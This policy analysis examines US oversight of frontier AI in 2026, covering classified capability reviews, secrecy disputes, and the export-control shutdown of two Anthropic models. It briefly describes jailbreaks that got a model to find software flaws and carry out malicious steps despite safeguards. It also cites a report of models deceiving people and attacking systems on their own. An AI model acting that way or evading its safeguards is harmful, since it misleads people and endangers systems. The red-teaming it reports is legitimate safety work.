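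A new law could change the results more than a new model would. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, as Amodei has proposed, the first task would become illegal too. The all-lawful-uses clause would then forbid both tasks, and a law-following AI would refuse to write the profiles. Under current law, a contractual ban covers more of the surveillance people fear but is hard to enforce, while a law-following AI would need no outside enforcement but would cover less. A supplier could combine them by training a model to refuse mass profiling even when it is legal. That would give the strongest protection in this example, but the Pentagon could also most easily portray it as a private company's veto.

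Even this combination limits the agency only in its dealings with one supplier. If the model refused, the agency could give the same files to a competitor's model or an open one, since matching names to records and summarizing them probably doesn't require a frontier model.

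## What happens when AI oversight is classified?

Since June 2026, the United States has been building a system of classified oversight, in which the government reviews new AI models but the law keeps its criteria or findings secret. The system is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The American public has to take much of this review on trust, as Anthropic did when it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

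### What the order sets up

Most of the controversy over *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns Section 3. That section gave three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking and related work. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency), and they had to consult the Commerce Department and several White House offices.

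A model becomes a covered frontier model if the NSA director finds that it exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability. The executive order's wording is slightly ambiguous and could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model. The director must consult the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The director need not consult the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testers.

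The definition covers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. This is odd, because the best argument for involving security agencies was their secret knowledge of weapons of mass destruction.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model will be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from public release as many accounts say, and the order sets no limit on how long partners may have a model before everyone else does.

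Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, still sees value in the section's government test for determining when a model has become dangerous, because a workable mandatory system would need one. The article considers the test a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

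### One model's path through review

Suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws, and the company decides to cooperate. The table follows the model from training to public release.

| Step | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| The company asks whether the unfinished model will be covered | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| Government testers run the classified benchmark | Nothing, though officials may share results with the company |
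| The NSA director finds that the model is covered | Nothing, because the threshold is secret and nobody has to announce the finding |
| The government has access for up to 30 days | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| The company and the government choose trusted partners | Nothing, unless the company or a partner reveals the names |
| The partners start using the model | Usually a company announcement of a limited release |
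| The company releases the model to everyone | The release, but not necessarily whether officials delayed it, or why |

The 30 days of government access matter most to the risk of concentrated power. If a model can find software flaws, the NSA could use it for its own spying. The order calls for restrictions on how the government may use a model during this period but leaves the details to the framework. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is allowed to use the model in its own operations before anyone else has it. Such use would be a form of the exclusive access that worries Forethought. A month's head start probably isn't enough for a coup, but the government could get another one with each new model.

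### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on Twitter because the company had planned an open launch. Adam Conner quotes both statements in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also opposed making such government vetting standard in the long run, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company. On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

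The order doesn't provide for this kind of delay, so someone who had read only the order would not have predicted it. The order lets the government examine a model before the partners get it, but officials asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from the public after the partners had it. OpenAI agreed, so the episode didn't formally conflict with the disclaimer about preclearance.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organizations had access under this arrangement by early August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

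### What the White House withheld

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the Trump administration's AI framework was finished but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the framework was unclassified but unpublished, and that the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

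The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to read it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an account of the meeting in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds details that the White House did not publish. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Officials told the companies that, for now, they would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less finished than the official had said.

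On September 1, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) says the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it. The government soon sent 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little.

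Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30, it told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

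- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May 24, which the government identified as the record that covers its legal authority.
- The remaining 46 pages are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early. They run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework.

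The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, which seems to conflict with the August reports that it wasn't classified. Officials may have classified some of it later, or the reports may have missed a few classified passages. Either way, the government maintained that it could not release any part of the seven pages. The framework was still unpublished in early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

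Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told civilian testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to stop issuing public reports of their model assessments. This was easy to do because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements that gave CAISI's parent agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

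### Why keep a test secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Suppose one of them requires a model to break into a common type of router through a flaw that the NSA knows about but the manufacturer doesn't. Anyone who read the test would learn about the flaw. Hickok, who opposes most of the order, grants that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

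Public tests are also easier to cheat on. A developer could train its model to score just below the threshold to avoid review. The list of partners may need protection too, because a spy who wanted an unreleased model could target the least secure organization that had it. The government says it is withholding the names partly for commercial reasons, because it derived them from confidential customer lists the companies gave it.

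These reasons justify much less secrecy than the government has imposed. An adversary would learn almost nothing about the tests from the number of models the NSA had reviewed, how long the reviews took or which statute officials relied on. Findings can sometimes be public as well. 高 notes that Britain's AI Security Institute warned in a published report of leading models deceiving people and attacking systems on their own. So at least one close ally thinks it can describe such dangers without helping attackers.

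### Who can check the reviewers?

The main objection from Hickok, who runs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is that nobody outside the system can check it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Researchers can't find out whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not know what the tests found.

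She compares this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts or journalists can later examine the records. The comparison goes a little too far, because publishing a hacking test can teach people how to hack, a risk that crash tests don't carry. But it works well for consistency, because if the NSA restricted one company's model and approved a rival's with the same score, only officials would know.

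Hickok also wrote in June that outsiders would not be able to get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. Protect Democracy's lawsuit has mostly proved her right so far. But it did force the government to list the records it held, and without that list the public wouldn't know that officials had been clearing partners since June.

She also objects on privacy grounds. The order doesn't mention privacy, but it gives the NSA early access to systems whose training data contains enormous amounts of information about ordinary people. The NSA has easier ways to get personal data than extracting it from a model, so the greater danger is probably that it will use the model to analyze the data it already has.

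Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

| De Mooy's question | What the public order provides | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capability above a secret threshold | Public categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence |
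| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners, with no rule for what follows | A maximum period, after which the company may release the model |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government choose together | Published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No appeal, and no rights that a court could enforce | A written explanation and an appeal to a different authority |
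| What will the public learn, and when? | Nothing in particular | Yearly statistics, unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

Her rule that review should end in release by default is the most demanding. If testers found something alarming on the last day, officials could still stop the model, but they would have to invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would keep officials from blocking a model simply by never finishing its review. The rule assumes such a power exists, and De Mooy points out that no statute lets the government force companies to hand over their models. Congress would have to create one, or officials would be tempted to stretch a law meant for something else, as they did with export controls in June.

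### A public threshold with secret tests

De Mooy answers her question about coverage with a compromise she takes from the export rules for encryption. Encryption scrambles data with a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. For much of the 1990s, American companies could fairly easily export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Stronger products faced much tighter controls. A 56-bit key allows 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. A company could count the bits and know which rules applied, while the NSA's methods of breaking codes stayed secret.

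The equivalent for AI would be a published list of hacking abilities that trigger review, or a published threshold for the computing power used in training. Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts and can plan ahead. But De Mooy warns that developers can structure their training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, and that cheap additional training can make a finished model more dangerous. She would therefore use a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and leave the rest to capability tests whose details can stay classified.

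Encryption key length is easier to regulate than hacking ability because anyone can count bits. If the published threshold were "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", a developer and the NSA could test the same model with different tools and disagree about whether it met the threshold. A published threshold also gives outsiders a clue about the government's own capabilities. In the 1990s, many cryptographers reasonably assumed that the NSA allowed exports of 40-bit encryption because it could break it.

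Still, that drawback is small compared with the benefit of rules that companies can follow. A developer could at least argue that the NSA had misapplied a published threshold, but may not know what to contest if the threshold is secret.

### Licensing without a license

Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the system is already a licensing regime in practice. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. The disclaimer in the order didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and Conner thinks it had surely noticed the action against Anthropic, its competitor.

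Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation.

The evidence of coercion is mostly circumstantial. The government's apparent reason for acting against Anthropic was a jailbreak, and nobody has pointed to a company that declined a review and was punished for it. But if every company takes a threat seriously, the government never has to carry it out, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence against coercion.

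The current arrangement may be even worse than Conner's comparison suggests. An agency that refuses a license normally has to make a formal decision, which the applicant can challenge in court, but a company that "volunteers" to delay its model has no such decision to challenge.

This informality makes favoritism easier. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about what officials might demand in return for approval. An AI company earns nothing from a model it can't release, so officials could begin with reasonable safety measures and later ask for changes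 to what the model will say about politics.

These cases are hypothetical, and Conner concedes that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He also allows that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. But if officials did favor one party or company, they would be very hard to catch because the partner list is secret. This is a serious weakness if the executive controlling the system is bent on entrenching itself.

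### Does secrecy keep intelligence agencies in charge?

Leicht expects secrecy to make intelligence agencies steadily harder to replace as overseers of AI. The reported order to CAISI fits this account, since a civilian body that publishes nothing will have trouble showing it could do the overseeing itself.

The history of encryption gives some reason to doubt him. In the early 1970s, the NSA was far ahead of everyone outside government in cryptography and kept nearly all its work secret. Academic researchers caught up anyway, starting with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 paper on how strangers can agree on a secret key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By 2000 the government had dropped most limits on exporting encryption. The NSA remained powerful, but it was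 no longer the only body that understood the subject.

Outsiders caught up in cryptography because they could study the codes themselves. They can also study an AI model once it is on sale, including by testing how well it hacks, but not while only the government and 100 approved organizations have it. Leicht's argument therefore depends a lot on how long models stay restricted. The 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 was too short to give the NSA an unbeatable lead. But if delays grew to a year, outsiders would always be studying models that the agencies had already finished studying.

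People close to the president may gain more power from this arrangement than intelligence agencies do. Companies sent their customer lists to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. Yicai reported in August that no single official was in charge of dealing with the companies, and that the national cyber director was leading the work jointly with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The NSA director decides which models are covered, but people closer to the president seem to have much of the say over who may use them. For anyone who fears an entrenched president, that is arguably worse than an entrenched NSA, because the NSA is a large agency with career staff who might object to an improper order, while a small White House office has fewer such people.

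### Secret agencies and opaque machines

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, explains in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) why secrecy is especially troublesome when it covers AI. National security agencies are one black box, because the public can't see what they do. AI systems are another, because even their developers can't fully explain how the systems reach their results. Deeks focuses mainly on the agencies' own use of AI, and on whether anyone can still ensure that the agencies act lawfully and competently and can justify their decisions.

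The two kinds of opacity make each other worse. A senator with a security clearance can get into the agency but may not understand the model, while an AI researcher may know how to probe the model but has no clearance. Very few people have both clearance and expertise, and most of them probably work for the agencies or their suppliers.

Her argument also applies to the review of companies' models. Suppose the NSA's tests indicate that a new model can shut down a power grid. A cleared senator asks whether this is true, and officials produce a score. The score might reflect a real ability or a badly built test, and the developer can't tell which by inspecting the model, because nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights. People usually handle this by having many testers try the same model in different ways and argue about the results. For example, Anthropic's own first explanation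 of the 2026 intrusions was wrong, and correcting it took further investigation. Classification leaves such corrections to a small group of people who may all share the same assumptions.

Secrecy also helps a dishonest official hide favoritism. If a favored company's model passes review and its competitor's doesn't, the official can cite a secret score that no outsider can reproduce.

### Which companies gain?

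Restricted access can concentrate power in companies as well as in the state. Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests examining how the order might empower industry and the White House together. On September 9, 28 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules with only the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator.

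*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that three of the largest developers reviewed the draft, while the government generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. A start-up that expects its next model to be good at hacking doesn't know how to prepare for review, whereas OpenAI can ask the employees who attended the meeting.

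Early access also favors the partners. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a few weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own weaknesses first. Since the government drew the partners from lists of the developers' customers, organizations that already buy from a leading AI company have an advantage. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but without a published list, the public can't tell how many of them have access.

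So far, though, the restrictions have also hurt the leading developers. OpenAI had to postpone a launch, and Anthropic temporarily lost the use of its best products. Developers of open-weight models avoid review for now, which gives them a head start over competitors whose closed models spend weeks in government review. That exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but can't recall an open one once people have downloaded it.

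Large companies' advantage is likely to grow if review becomes permanent. They can afford cleared employees, secure rooms and a few weeks without revenue, and a small competitor may not be able to. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with officials who can delay their products, which makes them less likely to object when those officials want something else.

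## How far do emergency and export powers reach?

Executive Order 14409 makes government review of new models voluntary. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off two of Anthropic's models. At a House hearing the next month, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next AI company take part in a review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

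Export law is one of three main sources of presidential power over AI companies. Only one of the three, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires a declared emergency.

| Law | Trigger | What it permits | How long it lasts | Who can review its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president considers it necessary for national defense | Making a company accept government contracts and fill them first | Until December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews the act | Federal courts |
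| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat | Blocking or regulating transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | One year, renewable without limit | Federal courts; Congress can end the emergency, but the president can veto that |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce finds a risk to national security | Requiring a license to export a technology or share it with a foreigner | Until Commerce withdraws the requirement | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |

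### Making a company supply the government

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The president can invoke Title I of the act when he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military can't get enough of it without causing serious hardship in the civilian market.

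Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly, using the Defense Production Act for vaccines, clean energy and natural gas. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The Biden administration also used it to oversee AI by making developers report their safety tests, as Boak described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind those reports in January 2025, but the act still lets a president demand information from companies.

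The act probably couldn't have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Pentagon could have turned to Anthropic's competitors, so Claude was hardly scarce. Title I also deals mainly with whose order a company fills first. Commerce's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic had never sold Claude without its two restrictions. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court had to decide.

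Unlike the other two laws, most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says this has been true from the start. The act lapsed for a time in late 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone says agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place orders under old ones. The current deadline of December 11 comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding package. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the package became law in early September.

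Regular renewal gives Congress a chance to change the terms. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41-0 for a bill that would limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could still meet that condition by declaring a national emergency himself, but he would have to do so publicly.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. A declared emergency can last for decades, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

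In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, ruling 6-3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the president's power to block foreigners' transactions, which matters more to AI companies. But it suggests the justices won't read a general verb in an old law as granting whatever power a president later finds useful.

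A president could try to use the act to stop an AI company from serving customers in a particular country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and that a president has already declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. But the order declaring that emergency was designed for imports. The act also forbids controls on "informational materials" such as books and films, which arguably include an AI model's answers. And it gives the president no obvious way to stop a company from serving an American customer.

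### Could a president seize a model?

None of these laws clearly lets the government take a model from its developer. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under the economic powers act, the government can confiscate only foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. A president who wanted to seize a model might therefore claim that the presidency itself grants the power to do so.

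President Truman made that claim during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the seizure was unlawful.

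Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to such cases. He divided presidential actions into three categories, according to what Congress had done:

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | Ordering a developer to fill a military contract first, if the Defense Production Act covers the contract |
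| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Copying a model to government servers after a sudden attack, if no statute addresses such a seizure |
| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizing a model after Congress has rejected a bill that would have allowed it |

The government's best basis for arguing that Congress has authorized a seizure may be the Selective Service Act of 1948. A section still in force lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it for factories and mines that produce "articles or materials", so a court would have to decide whether a datacenter counts as a plant and a trained model as an article.

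If no statute authorized a seizure, the developer would argue that Congress let the president's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so a seizure would fall in the category where presidential power is weakest. The government would answer that letting a power expire is different from forbidding it. The developer probably has the better argument, because in 1952 several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had considered authorizing seizures in labor disputes five years earlier and chosen not to.

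Winning in court might help an AI company less than it helped the steel companies. Truman returned the mills as soon as he lost, about eight weeks after taking them. A judge could order an agency to delete a copied model, but could not easily check whether other copies existed, or undo what the agency had already done with the model.

### How Anthropic lost two models

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 without seizing anything. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, along with Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of partners. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

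Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks said that the White House asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Kessler later told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

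On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice telling an individual company that it needs a license for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed Anthropic's letter, which covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, applied until Commerce revised or rescinded it.

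The order left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too. Export law generally treats people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor permanent residents, even if they live in the United States. An email address or a credit card doesn't reveal that status, and a business may send questions from thousands of employees through one account. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and no time to build one, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

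Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It later tested Amazon's technique on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

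Those results are good evidence about Amazon's jailbreak but weaker evidence about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. On June 9 Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers. After two more days, the team sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. Officials had some reason to worry about Fable 5, even if they acted on the weaker report.

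More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts quickly asked the administration to lift the order, and the British member of Parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had evaluated every company's models against the same standard and who would decide when access could resume.

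On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it didn't lift the restrictions on Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. For a few days, no one outside Anthropic could use either model except organizations the government had approved.

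Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

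Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Anthropic described this as an expansion of its existing work with the government, but a dispute over one jailbreak had led it to make commitments about models it had not yet built.

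### Is answering a prompt an export?

Ordinary users sent questions to a server running Fable 5 and got answers back, but never received a copy of the model. Export law covers sending a technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States, so Lutnick's order applied to these users only if answering their questions counts as one or the other.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that model weights would be the easiest thing to control, but that they stayed with Anthropic. A control on them would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees.

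Commerce's past positions also count against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, according to Mayer Brown, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it saw a gap in the law.

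Commerce has two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, access to the model starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, but export rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

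Rozenshtein suggests that an AI's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology under export law, which defines the term as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That argument could support controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick controlled the models themselves, including their harmless answers, such as those about poetry.

The order's geographic reach was also hard to justify. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but his order also applied to civilians in countries not on that list, such as Canada. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, had never been used. Commerce was probably entitled to restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but its case for cutting off ordinary users was weak. If the export statute doesn't cover an order, the order falls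 outside Jackson's first category, where presidential power is strongest because Congress has authorized the action.

In November 2026 Commerce took a safer legal route to controlling remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips in datacenters that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to the chips, which are actually exported. It is also public and covers a whole industry, unlike a letter to one company. But in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce's export bureau credits the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

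### Who could have overruled Lutnick?

Judges can normally strike down a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from this review. It also frees the Commerce Department from the usual duty to propose a rule and take public comments before issuing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on this second exemption.

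A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute. The doubt about prompts and exports would support the second argument, but judges accept that argument only when the government's error is extreme. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called this type of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a football term for a desperate last throw.

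Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency economic powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

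Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in effect, so an agency can sometimes avoid a ruling by withdrawing or relaxing the order first. For example, in the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded judges that requiring an export license for encryption code violated free speech. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, and the Commerce Department kept the power to require licenses.

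Other departments didn't review the order either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler testified that they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

### A quick response or a standing threat?

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* defends the order as a sign that the administration puts Americans' security first. There is a reasonable case for this view. A company that had invested in Anthropic, and had no obvious reason to harm it, warned officials about what they believed was one of the best hacking tools in existence. By Sacks's account, officials asked for a fix before ordering anything. A model can come back after a few weeks offline, but a successful attack on a hospital or power grid may do permanent damage. The controls ended once Anthropic improved its safeguards.

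The opposing view is that one official gained the power to switch off one company's products and can use it again whenever he likes. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Some supporters of oversight also objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer has backed serious attempts to make AI oversight reviewable, says that in export control authority the government had used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

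The need for speed could justify acting on June 12 before anyone had fully checked the evidence, but not going another two weeks without any independent check while Anthropic was running tests that undercut the original report. The order also wasn't very thorough as a safety measure. It named two models, and the America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls.

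The controls still had influence after Commerce withdrew them. When Kessler made his remark about "tools" more than two weeks later, he could point to Anthropic without threatening anyone in particular. A president who wanted favors from AI companies might find withdrawn controls more useful than a permanent ban, because a banned company would have nothing left to lose by suing.

### What advocates asked for

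Advocates proposed emergency powers over AI well before the Commerce Department improvised one. In early 2024, an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, commissioned by the State Department, recommended that Congress define emergency powers for fast-moving AI incidents. California's SB 1047, a more concrete proposal, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly, even during training. It would also have let the state's attorney general ask a court to step in if a developer's violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, was one of the bill's sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

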